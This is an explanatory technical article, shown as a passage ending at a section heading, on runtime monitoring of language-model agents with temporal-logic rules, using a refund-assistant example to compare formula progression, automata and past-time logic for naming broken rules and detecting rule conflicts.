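# Runtime monitoring of language-model outputs with symbolic temporal rules: naming the broken rule and recording a witness

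## Rules about sequences of outputs, and how a monitor checks them

Runtime verification checks a running system against a formally stated rule. A program called a monitor follows one run step by step and reports whether the run so far obeys the rule, breaks it, or leaves the outcome undecided. Engineers built the technique for conventional software, and early work at NASA's Ames Research Center aimed it at spacecraft, rovers and avionics. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied it to language models, particularly agents, which are language models that act on the world through software tools.

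These rules concern order and time. For example, a sales assistant must not ship a product until payment has cleared, and a support agent must give its identification number before it discusses anything else. No single output breaks such a rule on its own, because whether an output is proper depends on what came before it. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the fullest treatment for language models. It proposes a family of monitoring algorithms called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), which takes rules written in a temporal logic some fifty years old.

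### Checking one run instead of proving a program

Runtime verification falls between model checking and testing, two more familiar ways of checking software. Model checking examines every possible execution of a system against a property, and so amounts to a proof. However, it needs a precise model of the system, and there are often too many states to explore in practice. Testing runs the system on a chosen set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

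A monitor checks whether an observed execution belongs to the set of executions that a rule allows. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, uses formal languages to contrast this with model checking, which must show that all of a system's executions belong to the allowed set. For most logics, checking a single execution is a far easier computation. But monitoring is incomplete in the same way as testing, so a run with no violations doesn't guarantee that the next run will have none.

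Runtime verification is most similar to oracle-based testing, in which a tester feeds inputs to a system and a second program, the oracle, judges the outputs. Testers usually write the oracle directly, whereas in runtime verification an algorithm generates the monitor from a high-level rule, so changing the check only requires editing the rule. The same monitor can work online, during the run, or offline, on a stored log. Alamdari and colleagues call the offline use auditing.

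Language models more or less have to be checked at runtime. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that formal verification before deployment is impractical because these models are stochastic, their developers update them continually, and their internal reasoning is opaque. It is a vision paper and reports no experiment, but its premise is modest. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, takes the same position on any pipeline that contains a large language model, and adds that runtime verification supplements static proof and does not replace it. Runtime monitoring also suits companies that build products on someone else's model, because they often have no access to the weights or source code and a monitor needs only the inputs and outputs.

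In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for reasoning about programs. Monitoring of temporal-logic rules developed around 2000, and the name "runtime verification" comes from a 2001 workshop.

### Traces, propositions and labels

A trace is the ordered record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions during one run. Alamdari and colleagues treat the model as a black box that receives an input at each step and produces an output that depends on the whole history up to that point. They allow empty inputs, so an analyst can count each sentence of a long reply as a step. A step can also be a conversational turn or a tool call (a request by the model to run an outside function, such as a payment). The choice of step determines what "before" and "next" mean in every rule.

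Rules in temporal logic do not mention raw text. They mention propositions, which are statements that are true or false at one step of the trace, such as "a refund is issued". Whatever decides which propositions hold at each step is the labelling function. In symbols it is a function

L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P

where I is the set of possible inputs, O the set of possible outputs and P the set of propositions. It takes the sequence of input-output pairs so far and returns the set of propositions that are true now. It takes the whole sequence because the latest message is often not enough. "Yes, go ahead" counts as an approval only in the light of the question that preceded it.

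Designers fill this role in different ways. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking tool-using agents, uses as little interpretation as possible. Its rules refer directly to tool calls with typed arguments, and the recorded call and its response determine which propositions hold. *MENTOR* (2026), a system placed between an agent and its environment, uses a language model as the labeller because the task and some of the tool outputs are in ordinary prose. The logic described below takes the labels as given, so wrong labels can lead to wrong verdicts.

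### Linear temporal logic

LTL is propositional logic, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "implies", plus a few operators about time.

| Operator | Written | Meaning at a given step |
|---|---|---|
| next | ○p | p holds at the following step |
| always | □p | p holds now and at every later step |
| eventually | ◇p | p holds now or at some later step |
| until | p U q | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that |
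| weak until | p W q | the same, except that q may never come, in which case p holds forever |

Many papers write X, G and F for next, always and eventually. Only next and until are basic. "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", "always p" for "not eventually not p", and p W q for (p U q) ∨ □p.

In the table, "always" and "eventually" both include the present step. In p U q, p must hold at every step before q first holds, but it need not hold at the same step as q.

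The two kinds of until can give different results when the awaited event never happens. Bauer and colleagues use the example ¬spawn U init for a C++ program in which no thread may start before initialisation has finished. Under the ordinary until, a run in which initialisation never happens breaks the rule even if no thread ever starts. That is reasonable for a program that is supposed to initialise, but not for a refund desk, where a customer who only asked about opening hours would cause a violation because no approval ever came. English uses "until" for both meanings, so whoever writes the formula has to choose between them.

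### A refund assistant with three rules

For example, suppose a customer-service assistant handles one order per session and can issue refunds through a tool. This example needs only three propositions: *approve* (someone with authority approves a refund), *refund* (the assistant issues a refund) and *confirm* (the assistant sends the customer a confirmation).

Rule A is "no refund until approval", written ¬refund W approve. It has the same form as a customer-service rule from Alamdari and colleagues, that the product must not ship until after payment is confirmed. As written, rule A is permanently satisfied once an approval arrives, so one approval permits any number of refunds. The rule also permits a refund in the same step as the approval.

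Rule B is "at most one refund", written □(refund → ○□¬refund). It means that if a refund occurs at any step, no refund occurs from the next step onward. Without the "next" operator (○), the part in parentheses would be refund → □¬refund, which would forbid even the first refund because "always" (□) includes the present step.

Rule C is "every refund is eventually confirmed", written □(refund → ◇confirm). Specification writers call this form the response pattern, and it is common in business software. For example, someone must eventually pay every invoice received.

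The rules are simple partly because the example is simple. A proposition carries no data, so if the desk served many orders in one session, rule B would forbid a refund to the second customer. The designer would then need a separate proposition for each order, or a richer language. *MENTOR* pairs its temporal formulas with a second set of constraints on the permitted arguments of each call. Other requirements fall outside LTL because they need numerical aggregation, which a true-or-false temporal logic lacks. *SoK* gives the example of a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling window.

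Suppose the session runs for six steps and then ends. An approval comes at step 2, and the assistant issues refunds at steps 3 and 5. Nothing relevant happens at the other steps.

### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

LTL was made for infinite sequences, but a monitor only ever has the beginning of one. After step 1 of the refund session, it is too early to call rule A true or false, because the assistant has issued no refund yet but may issue an unapproved one at step 2.

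Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed a way out in 2006, which the TRAC algorithms adopt. They keep the formulas of LTL and give each one a truth value on a finite trace by considering every way in which the trace could continue. For a finite trace u and a formula φ, the verdict is

- satisfied, if uσ satisfies φ for every infinite continuation σ;
- violated, if uσ satisfies φ for no infinite continuation σ;
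- open, in all other cases.

(Their own word for the last is "inconclusive".) Applied to the refund session, the definition gives these verdicts:

| Step | What holds | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | open | open | open |
| 2 | approve | satisfied | open | open |
| 3 | refund | satisfied | open | open |
| 4 | nothing | satisfied | open | open |
| 5 | refund | satisfied | violated | open |
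| 6 | nothing; the session ends | satisfied | violated | open |

Rule A reaches its final verdict at step 2, before any money moves, because nothing after the approval can break it. Rule B stays open through the first refund and fails at the second. Rule C stays open throughout.

A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a trace after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. Bauer and colleagues take the term from work by Kupferman and Vardi in 2001. A good prefix is one after which every continuation satisfies the rule. Steps 1 to 5 form a bad prefix for rule B, and steps 1 and 2 form a good prefix for rule A. Any continuation of a bad prefix is also bad, so a violation is permanent once established. When a violation has a bad prefix, the last step of the shortest one is the earliest point at which a monitor could detect the violation. "Violated at step 5" therefore means that the rule could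 still be satisfied after step 4 but not after step 5.

A monitor can reach these verdicts without enumerating infinite futures. Bauer and colleagues compile each formula into a finite-state machine that reads one step at a time. TRAC instead uses progression, which rewrites the formula after every step.

### Rules that no finite run can settle

Rules A and B are both safety rules, which informally means that they forbid something bad. Formally, every infinite trace that breaks a safety rule has a bad prefix, so a monitor with correct labels will catch every violation if it runs long enough.

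Rule C is a liveness rule, one that requires something good to happen. Formally, a rule is a liveness rule if every finite trace can be continued into one that satisfies it. Rule C has no bad prefix, because the confirmation could still arrive at the next step, however long the customer has waited. It has no good prefix either, because even after a confirmation the assistant could issue another refund and never confirm it. The verdict on rule C is therefore always "open".

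A monitor can never reach a verdict on rule C because the rule puts "eventually" inside "always", so the obligation can start again at any time. The plain formula ◇confirm is also a liveness rule, but a monitor can report it satisfied at the first confirmation. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad, and every finite trace is ugly for rule C.

This is common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a public collection that other researchers had gathered in a survey of specifications used in practice. For 43 of them (44 according to a later passage in the paper), the monitor had a single state and could only output "inconclusive", so under this semantics nearly half of the formulas were useless for monitoring.

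When a session ends, a rule can still be "open" in two different situations. If the assistant had stopped after one refund, rule B would have ended open because a second refund could still have followed, and nothing would have been wrong. Rule C also ends open, but a customer has not received the required confirmation. A usable monitor has to distinguish these cases, so it needs a separate end-of-session check for finite traces.

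One remedy is to refine the verdict. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, split the open case into "possibly violating" and "possibly conforming". Under this scheme, rule C is "possibly conforming" after step 2, then becomes "possibly violating" with the refund at step 3 and remains so. If the session ends in that state, the obligation was not met.

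Another is to make the ending itself an event. In *MENTOR* the agent closes an interaction with a special call named *done*, the rules can include obligations that the agent must discharge before that call, and the system blocks *done* while the task is incomplete. With a proposition *end* for the close of the session, rule C becomes

□(refund → (¬end W confirm))

or, in words, after a refund the session may not end until a confirmation has gone out. This is a safety rule. If *end* holds at step 6, the six steps form a bad prefix for it, and the verdict changes from open to violated.

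A deadline has a similar effect. Alamdari and colleagues include one in a cooking game they use as a test environment. The agent may take the knife only if it chops, slices or dices something within the next four steps, and a violation counts only at the fourth step. If rule C required a confirmation within two steps of each refund, the refund at step 3 would produce a violation at step 5.

Both rewritings change what the rule means, and the new meaning may not suit the business. The original rule sets no deadline for the confirmation. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of an invoice, where payment months later still complies. A refund desk that sends its confirmations by overnight email would break the end-of-session version every day. That version also needs the trace to contain a reliable record of the session's end, which a dropped connection may not leave. Someone who knows the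 process has to decide which version the company wants.

Under the end-of-session version, the refund session breaks two rules and keeps one. A monitor that returned a single pass-or-fail result for the whole session would report only "fail". A supervisor might then reasonably suspect an unapproved refund, even though the session kept rule A, which forbids one. The actual problems are a duplicate payment at step 5 and a missing message to the customer. These need different repairs, so the supervisor needs to know which rules were broken.

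## Keeping a rule as a formula while the run unfolds

TRAC keeps each rule as a formula and rewrites it after every step, so that it always describes what the rest of the trace must satisfy. This rewriting is called progression, and its result is the residual formula. In the refund session, rule B at first allows a refund. After the refund at step 3, the residual formula also forbids any further refund. The monitor no longer needs step 3 to reach later verdicts, because the residual formula contains everything about the past that still matters to the rule.

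The method comes from automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza set out the rewriting rules in a 2000 paper on guiding such searches with temporal logic. Their planner progressed a formula along each partial plan and abandoned the plan once the formula became false. About the same time, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu used formula rewriting at NASA Ames to monitor Java programs. *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification* (Roşu and Havelund, 2005) also describes how the technique was applied to the planetary rover K9, whose controller was a 35,000-line C++ program. A test tool generated plans for the rover, wrote temporal formulas for each plan, and monitored the resulting runs against them. A typical formula required that an action, once started, eventually succeed.

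### The rewriting rules

Let σ be the set of propositions that hold at the current step, and let prg(φ, σ) be the formula φ progressed through that step. There is one rule for each kind of formula:

| Formula | After progression through σ |
|---|---|
| True, False | unchanged |
| p (a proposition) | True if p is in σ, otherwise False |
| ¬φ | ¬prg(φ, σ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | prg(φ, σ) ∧ prg(ψ, σ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | prg(φ, σ) ∨ prg(ψ, σ) |
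| ○φ | φ |
| φ U ψ | prg(ψ, σ) ∨ (prg(φ, σ) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |
| □φ | prg(φ, σ) ∧ □φ |
| ◇φ | prg(φ, σ) ∨ ◇φ |

The monitor replaces each bare proposition with its truth value at the current step. "Next φ" becomes φ, which the monitor checks at the next step. The last three rules split a formula into a part about now and a part about later. For example, "always φ" requires φ to hold now and "always φ" to hold from the next step. "φ until ψ" requires either that ψ holds now, or that φ holds now and "φ until ψ" holds from the next step.

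The rule for weak until has the same form as the rule for U, with W in place of U. A monitor therefore handles the two operators the same way at every step, and they differ only if the formula carries over forever.

Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, state the property that makes the rules correct. For any step σ and any infinite trace w that follows it,

σw satisfies φ if and only if w satisfies prg(φ, σ).

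So after any number of steps, the whole trace satisfies the original rule exactly when the rest of the trace satisfies the residual formula. The steps read so far therefore form a bad prefix if the residual is False and a good prefix if it is True.

After each rewriting, the monitor simplifies the formula with ordinary logical equations. It replaces True ∧ φ with φ, False ∧ φ with False, True ∨ φ with True, and False ∨ φ with φ. It also merges duplicates, so φ ∧ φ becomes φ.

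### Three rules through six steps

Rule B is □(refund → ○□¬refund), and "refund → x" is short for "¬refund ∨ x". At step 3, where a refund occurs, progression gives

prg(B, {refund}) = (¬True ∨ □¬refund) ∧ B = □¬refund ∧ B.

The "next" in the rule has become a ban that starts at step 4. The table shows each rule's residual formula after each step, where A, B and C stand for the original formulas.

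| Step | What holds | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | A | B | C |
| 2 | approve | True | B | C |
| 3 | refund | True | □¬refund ∧ B | ◇confirm ∧ C |
| 4 | nothing | True | □¬refund ∧ B | ◇confirm ∧ C |
| 5 | refund | True | False | ◇confirm ∧ C |
| 6 | nothing; the session ends | True | False | ◇confirm ∧ C |

Rule B has the same verdict, "open", after step 2 and after step 4, but the residual formulas differ. The assistant may still issue a refund after step 2 but not after step 4. The refund at step 5 turns □¬refund into False.

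In rule C, the first refund creates the obligation ◇confirm, and the second creates another copy of it. The two copies merge, so a single confirmation would discharge both. This matches rule C, which requires some confirmation after each refund but not a separate one for each. A company that wants one message per refund needs a different rule.

For the end-of-session version of rule C, the remaining formula is ¬end W confirm from step 3 until the session ends at step 6, when it becomes False.

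If a rule is still open when a session ends, a monitor can evaluate its residual formula under an assumption about what follows the last step. Roşu and Havelund assume that the last state repeats forever. They rejected the alternative of making every proposition false because related propositions such as "gate up" and "gate down" would then both be false. Their assumption suits lasting states better than events. If a session ended on its only refund, repeating the last step would repeat the refund and break rule B.

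A version of LTL for finite traces avoids the imaginary continuation. ContrAgent, a framework for supervising tool-using agents that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, uses such a version. An "eventually" that is still unmet at the end of the session counts as a failure. A "next" also fails when no next step exists, so rule B as written would fail the same one-refund session. Writing the rule as □(refund → ¬○◇refund) avoids this problem and means the same thing on infinite traces.

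### TRAC's base loop

The base version of TRAC starts with the rule as its current formula and repeats five actions at every step:

1. It passes the next input to the model and receives the output. When it audits a stored log, it reads both from the log.
2. It applies the labelling function to the history so far.
3. It progresses the current formula through the resulting set of propositions.
4. If the formula has changed, it adds the step to the execution witness.
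5. It compares the formula with True and False and reports "satisfied", "violated" or, if the formula is neither, "not violated or satisfied yet".

Alamdari and colleagues allow either a separate formula for each rule or one formula that joins the rules with "and". Once a formula becomes True or False, later progression steps leave it unchanged.

Their soundness theorem covers any LTL formula and any finite history. If TRAC returns "violated", no continuation of the history can satisfy the rule, and if it returns "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. The proof uses the correctness property above. The theorem assumes a perfect labelling function, which assigns every relevant proposition and no incorrect ones.

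Both halves of that condition matter, because progression treats any proposition missing from the set as false. If the labeller overlooked the approval at step 2, rule A would become False at step 3, and nothing later in the session could reverse the verdict. Bauer and Falcone faced a similar problem in cars and other systems with many components, where each local monitor reads only some of the sensors. When a monitor in their version cannot observe a proposition p, it rewrites p as "p held at the previous step" instead of treating it as false, and a monitor that can observe p later determines whether it held. TRAC cannot represent this uncertainty, because its labelling function can only include a proposition or leave it out.

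TRAC with Reset, a variant from Alamdari and colleagues, restores the original formula after every "violated" or "satisfied" verdict. They intend it for noisy labels and for counting how often a system breaks a rule. But a reset can change what a rule means. In the refund session, the approval at step 2 satisfies rule A, and the monitor then restores ¬refund W approve. The refund at step 3 now comes before any new approval, so the monitor reports a violation there and another at step 5, even though the session satisfies rule A as written. With rule B, a reset can make the monitor miss a violation. After the violation at step 5, it restarts with no record of earlier refunds, so it would not flag a third refund, only a fourth. Anyone who counts violations this way has to check what each rule means after a reset.

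### Formulas that rewriting cannot settle

TRAC is sound but incomplete, which means that it sometimes reports "open" when the correct verdict is "violated" or "satisfied". The standard example is ◇p ∧ □¬p, or "p eventually happens, and p never happens". No trace can satisfy this formula, so it is violated from the start. But at a step where p does not hold, progression gives

prg(◇p ∧ □¬p, ∅) = (False ∨ ◇p) ∧ (True ∧ □¬p) = ◇p ∧ □¬p.

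The formula □¬p stays unchanged after each step in which p does not occur, so if p never occurs, the monitor reports "open" forever. It detects a violation only if p occurs, because the formula then becomes False.

This happens because rewriting and tidying do not check whether two parts of a formula can be true together. Sometimes this only delays the verdict. Roşu and Havelund give the example ○○A ∧ ○○¬A, which requires A to be both true and false two steps from now. Their rewriting algorithm detects the contradiction only after two more events.

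In their 2011 preprint, Bauer and Falcone stated that every residual other than True or False corresponds to the open verdict. The formula ◇p ∧ □¬p is a counterexample. In the 2016 journal version, they acknowledge such exceptions but write that they "seldom occur in real specifications", a phrase Alamdari and colleagues quote.

That reply is convincing for a single rule, since few people would write a requirement that contradicts itself, but less convincing for a set of rules. Suppose the refund desk adds a rule that a customer who opts out of messages receives no more confirmations: □(optout → □¬confirm). This is compatible with rule C, and a session without refunds satisfies both. But if a customer receives a refund and opts out before the confirmation goes out, the residuals are ◇confirm and □¬confirm, which together have the troublesome form. If the monitor keeps the rules separate,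 it correctly reports each as open, because either could still be satisfied alone. If it joins them in one formula, it should report a violation but doesn't. In both cases, the supervisor isn't warned that the assistant can no longer satisfy both rules. ContrAgent tests before the run whether all its rules can hold together, but this pair would pass because the conflict arises only after certain events.

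After each step, a complete monitor would need to check whether any continuation can still satisfy the residual formula, and whether any can still violate it. Roşu and Havelund built such a checker but warn that it requires a lot of computation. For ordinary LTL the problem is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. The amount of computation may be acceptable for a few short rules, especially since the monitor only has to repeat the check when the residual changes.

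### How large a residual formula can grow

The rules for until, always and eventually each copy the original operator into the result, so the formula would keep growing if the monitor never simplified it. After a thousand steps without a confirmation, ◇confirm would have a thousand copies of "False ∨" in front of it. Rule C would gain another ◇confirm with every unconfirmed refund. Bauer and Falcone observe that, in practice, simplification usually prevents this growth.

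Roşu and Havelund prove that, in the worst case, the residual grows exponentially with the size of the original formula, and that for some formulas no method of rewriting avoids this. The growth is never worse than exponential because progression only combines parts of the original formula with "and", "or" and "not". If the formula has m parts, the residual can always be written as at most 2^m groups joined by "or", where each group joins at most m parts or their negations with "and".

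This bound does not depend on the length of the trace. With simplification, step 10,000 of a session takes no longer in the worst case than step 10, as long as the labelling function takes constant time. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs, ContrAgent added 0.16 milliseconds per tool call, with pattern matching and counters supplying the labels. If a language model supplies the labels, its calls will take far longer than rewriting a short rule.

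The simple equations above do not remove every redundancy. In the residual □¬refund ∧ B, for example, B is redundant because a session with no further refunds has at most one more. The monitor therefore displays a longer formula than necessary, which affects readers more than machines.

### Compiling the rule into an automaton

Runtime verification tools more commonly compile the rule into a finite-state machine, or automaton, before the run. Rule B needs three states: no refund yet, one refund, and violated. These correspond exactly to the residuals B, □¬refund ∧ B and False. During the run, the monitor only has to look up the next state.

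Compilation also removes the incompleteness. The construction can determine in advance which states have no acceptable continuation, so ◇p ∧ □¬p becomes a machine whose only state is "violated". However, the number of states is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, suppose the assistant must send a satisfaction survey exactly ten steps after every refund. The monitor has to track which of the last ten steps contained a refund, so the automaton needs at least 2^10 = 1,024 states. A residual formula for the same rule contains the rule and at most ten pending surveys.

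Roşu and Havelund developed an automaton generator alongside their rewriting algorithm. Its machines have the smallest possible number of states and detect every violation immediately. They also test propositions in an order that reduces evaluation time, since evaluating a proposition can take longer than moving between states. This is useful where each label requires a call to a language model. For rule C, if no confirmation is pending, the monitor can test for a refund first and skip the confirmation test if there was no refund. If a confirmation is pending, the monitor needs to test only for the confirmation. Alamdari and colleagues claim that progression saves work in a similar way, because a monitor can evaluate parts of the formula only when it needs them.

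The two methods can be combined. A rewriting monitor gradually builds the automaton during the run if it stores each residual it computes and what each set of labels turned it into. Roşu and Havelund found that this caching made their program faster by almost an order of magnitude. ContrAgent also combines the methods. Xiao and colleagues define each checker as a pair of automata, one for what the agent may assume about its environment and one for what it must guarantee. The running system keeps a residual formula as the state of each automaton and progresses that formula, without ever constructing the automata in full. Because it relies on progression, its reports of violations are sound but can come late.

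Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression partly because the residual formula stays readable and partly because an operator can add or remove a rule without recompiling anything. The second advantage is largest when all rules share one automaton, because an operator would have to rebuild it after every change. With one automaton per rule, adding a rule requires compiling only that rule, which is quick if the rule is short. Whether the compiled monitor can still identify the broken rule also depends on whether the rules share an automaton.

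### Looking backwards instead of forwards

Past-time temporal logic replaces operators about the future with operators about what has already happened. "Once φ" means that φ holds now or held at some earlier step, "previously φ" means that φ held one step ago, and "φ since ψ" means that ψ held at some step up to now and φ has held at every step after it. The refund rules then become:

- Rule A: □(refund → once approve)
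- Rule B: □(refund → ¬previously once refund)
- Rule C, end-of-session version: □(end → ¬(¬confirm since (refund ∧ ¬confirm)))

The last formula means that when the session ends, no refund may still lack a confirmation.

The monitor does not rewrite these formulas. It stores one truth value for each past-time operator and updates it at every step from the current labels and the previous value:

once φ, now = φ now, or once φ at the previous step

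φ since ψ, now = ψ now, or both φ now and (φ since ψ) at the previous step

For rule A, "once approve" becomes true at step 2 and stays true, so the refund at step 3 passes. For rule B, "once refund" becomes true at step 3, so the stored value is already true at step 5 and the refund there breaks the rule. The amount of memory is fixed in advance, and each step takes one pass over the formula. In *Efficient monitoring of safety properties*, Havelund and Roşu (2003) gave two algorithms for rules of this form ("always P", where P is about the past), one that uses rewriting and one that generates efficient code from the formula.

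Past-time rules also avoid the problem with resets. The monitor can keep updating its stored values after a violation, so it would flag a third and a fourth refund and would never require a second approval.

Future-time formulas can be checked just as efficiently if the monitor reads the trace in reverse. Roşu and Havelund describe an algorithm that does this, starting at the last step and taking time proportional to the length of the trace. It cannot supervise a live session because it requires the complete trace, but an auditor could use it on a finished log.

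Several groups apply past-time logic to language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks an agent's plan against temporal formulas before the agent carries it out. TemporalGuard, a runtime counterpart, uses a past-time logic to enforce constraints on the conversation so far, according to *CaMeLoT*. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) puts past-time operators into the conditions that decide which branch a multi-agent workflow takes. These operators refer only to the causal history visible to the agent making the choice, because agents working in parallel may have no common clock.

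The past-time form suits a monitor that has to allow or block an action immediately, since whether a refund may go ahead depends on earlier events. It is less suited to open obligations. The original rule C, with no deadline and no end of session, has no equivalent of the form "always P". The stored values also record that a refund is unconfirmed, whereas the residual ◇confirm expresses what the assistant still has to do. TRAC's intervening version translates the residual into English and inserts it into the model's prompt.

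| | Progression | Compiled automaton | Past-time rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept between steps | the residual formula | the current state | one truth value per past-time operator |
| Work before the run | none | building the machine, at worst doubly exponential in the formula's length | little |
| Work at each step | rewriting, at worst exponential in the formula's length | one transition | one pass over the formula |
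| What a person can read | the obligations still in force | a state number, unless someone has annotated the states | which relevant events have happened |
| Adding a rule | add a formula | compile another machine, or rebuild a shared one | add a formula and its stored values |

Adding a rule mid-session takes more work than the last row shows, whichever method the monitor uses. The labelling function has to recognise any new propositions, and the new rule has no record of earlier steps. If the refund desk introduced rule B after step 4, the monitor would treat the refund at step 5 as the first one and accept it. To catch the duplicate, the operator would have to run the new rule over the stored log from step 1 before applying it to the live session.

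## Naming the rule that was broken

In the refund session, a monitor that keeps rules A, B and C as three formulas can report that rule B failed at step 5, because only rule B's formula became False there. Alamdari and colleagues present this as a main advantage of progression over automata. They argue that progression keeps each rule in its own symbolic form, so a monitor can pinpoint the violated rule and describe the violation, and that compiling a set of rules into one automaton loses this ability.

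The argument compares separate formulas with a merged automaton, so the advantage could come from keeping the rules separate or from keeping them as formulas. The two combinations it omits, separate automata and merged formulas, show which of these is responsible.

### Separate automata and merged formulas

In 2011, Maggi, Montali and colleagues, in *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic*, built monitors of both kinds from automata. Their example is an investor who has to follow four rules:

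- after receiving money, invest it in bonds or stocks before receiving more;
- after choosing low risk, buy bonds at some later point;
- receive a high yield only after buying stocks;
- never both buy bonds and receive a high yield.

Each rule compiles to a small automaton, and the four automata have 12 states in total. If the monitor runs them side by side, each one shows the status of its own rule, so one automaton per rule identifies the broken rule just as well as one formula per rule does.

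Maggi and colleagues also merge the four into a "global" automaton. Suppose the investor receives money, buys bonds and then receives a high yield. The high yield breaks two rules, because the investor holds bonds and never bought stocks. The global automaton moves to a "fail" state, which covers every situation in which the investor can no longer satisfy all the rules. Maggi and colleagues acknowledge that this automaton cannot identify the broken rules, so Alamdari and colleagues are right about a plain merged automaton.

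A coloured automaton can identify which rules were broken. Like the global automaton, it is a single machine, but each state carries a mark, or colour, for the status of each rule. It keeps separate the hopeless situations that the global automaton merges into "fail". After the same three events, the colours show two broken rules and two intact ones. The combined machine can be large, and for this example it could need up to 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 72 states. Once it is built, finding the status of every rule takes constant time, however many rules there are.

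Merging the rules also hides which one was broken under progression. Joining the refund rules with "and" gives the formula A ∧ B ∧ C, which becomes True ∧ False ∧ (◇confirm ∧ C) at step 5 and simplifies to False. A program could inspect the formula before simplification and find that □¬refund had failed, but nothing in the formula links that part to rule B.

Sometimes a failed part of the formula can't be traced back to the rule it came from. Suppose the desk has the opt-out rule, which forbids confirmations once a customer opts out, and adds rule D, "no messages after the account is closed". If confirmations are the only messages, rule D is □(close → ○□¬confirm). When a customer opts out and then closes the account, both rules leave the residual □¬confirm, and simplification merges the two copies. A later confirmation breaks both rules, but the joined formula contains only one failed part.

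| | One per rule | All rules merged |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | names the rule and shows what it still required | False, with no name |
| Automaton | names the rule | "fail", with no name unless the states are coloured |

The name of the broken rule therefore comes from keeping the rules separate. Rewriting adds a readable description of what the rule still required when it failed, in this case "no further refunds". An automaton provides this description only if someone annotates its states.

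### Two open rules that no continuation can satisfy

A monitor that checks each rule separately misses conflicts between rules. Like the opt-out rule, rule D can conflict with a pending confirmation. If the assistant issues a refund at step 3 and the customer closes the account at step 4, before any confirmation, rules C and D both stay open even though no continuation satisfies both.

The monitor will eventually name one of the two rules, depending on what the assistant does next. If the assistant sends the confirmation, the monitor reports a violation of rule D. If it sends nothing, an end-of-session check reports rule C as unmet. Either report is correct, but a supervisor who reads only that report may change the assistant so that it breaks the other rule next time.

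Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models*, use a separate verdict for conflicts between rules. Among the rules they monitored for ships, one requires a ship that moors to use its engine at some time, before or after mooring, and another forbids a ship from travelling both by engine and by sail. If a ship moors and then sets sail, it can still satisfy either rule, but not both.

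Their monitor checks the rules separately and together. If the combined check fails but no single rule has failed, the monitor looks for a minimal conflicting set. No continuation can satisfy all the rules in such a set, but dropping any one of them would remove the conflict. The monitor gives these rules the verdict "in conflict", in addition to the usual verdicts of permanently or possibly satisfied or violated. At the refund desk, it would report at step 4 that rules C and D conflict, before the assistant had broken either, and would leave rules A and B out of the report.

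A monitor based on progression could give the same warning if it ran the expensive satisfiability check that TRAC omits.

### Looking for conflicts before the run

Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent searches for conflicts earlier, while users are preparing their library of rules. If no trace can satisfy all the rules, it lists every minimal unsatisfiable core, which is a set of rules that cannot all hold together but can if any one is removed. For example, a rule that requires a confirmation in every session and a rule that forbids all confirmations form a core. Users then know which rules to revise, even in a large library. The check also includes basic arithmetic, so it detects that "at most five calls" excludes "more than seven calls".

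Rules C and D would pass this test. An author could expose their conflict by adding a scenario to the library as a temporary extra formula:

◇(refund ∧ ¬confirm ∧ ○(close ∧ ¬confirm))

This formula describes a refund followed at the next step by the closure of the account, with no confirmation at either step. Any two of the three formulas can be true together, but all three cannot, so the core would consist of rule C, rule D and the scenario. However, the author has to think of the scenario first. A check during the run doesn't require that, but it finds the conflict only after the customer has closed the account.

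Neither check determines how to resolve the conflict. The desk could change rule D to exempt confirmations it already owes, or it could end the duty in rule C when an account closes.

### Failed assumptions and failed guarantees

Something the customer did brought rules C and D into conflict. ContrAgent can record that a rule depended on conditions outside the agent's control. Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract with an assumption, which describes what the environment must provide, and a guarantee, which describes what the agent must do in return. The environment includes user messages, tool results, permissions and the actions of other agents. In one of their examples, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps its refunds within the authorised limit.

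During a run, each contract has one of three values:

- *idle*, if the assumption has permanently failed;
- *fail*, if the guarantee has permanently failed and the assumption has not;
- *active*, in all other cases.

A report identifies the contract, the action involved, and whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. If the policy service breaks the assumption and the agent then issues an excessive refund, the report attributes the violation to the service. ContrAgent also separates assumptions from guarantees when it searches for conflicts. If the assumptions in a core contradict each other, the contracts can never apply together, so ContrAgent does not count them as conflicting.

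This gives a supervisor more information than a rule name alone, but a failed assumption may not be why the agent broke its guarantee. Suppose the contract for rule B assumes that the payment service will send a settlement notice during the session. In an audit of the log, the duplicate refund at step 5 changes the contract's value to *fail*. If the session ends without a settlement notice, the final value is *idle*. The report then points to the payment service, although the missing notice had nothing to do with the duplicate refund. Xiao and colleagues recognise that when an assumption depends on future events, attribution stays conditional until the session ends. The final attribution can still be misleading, because the contract excuses the agent whenever the assumption fails, regardless of why the agent broke its guarantee.

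Another limitation is that ContrAgent's assumptions can refer only to the environment. The desk might want to assume that no customer closes an account while a confirmation is due, but whether one is due depends on the assistant's own refunds and messages. The nearest available assumption is that the customer never closes the account. That would excuse every missing confirmation after a closure, even one that the assistant had already had a week to send.

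### The broken rule, the cause and the blame

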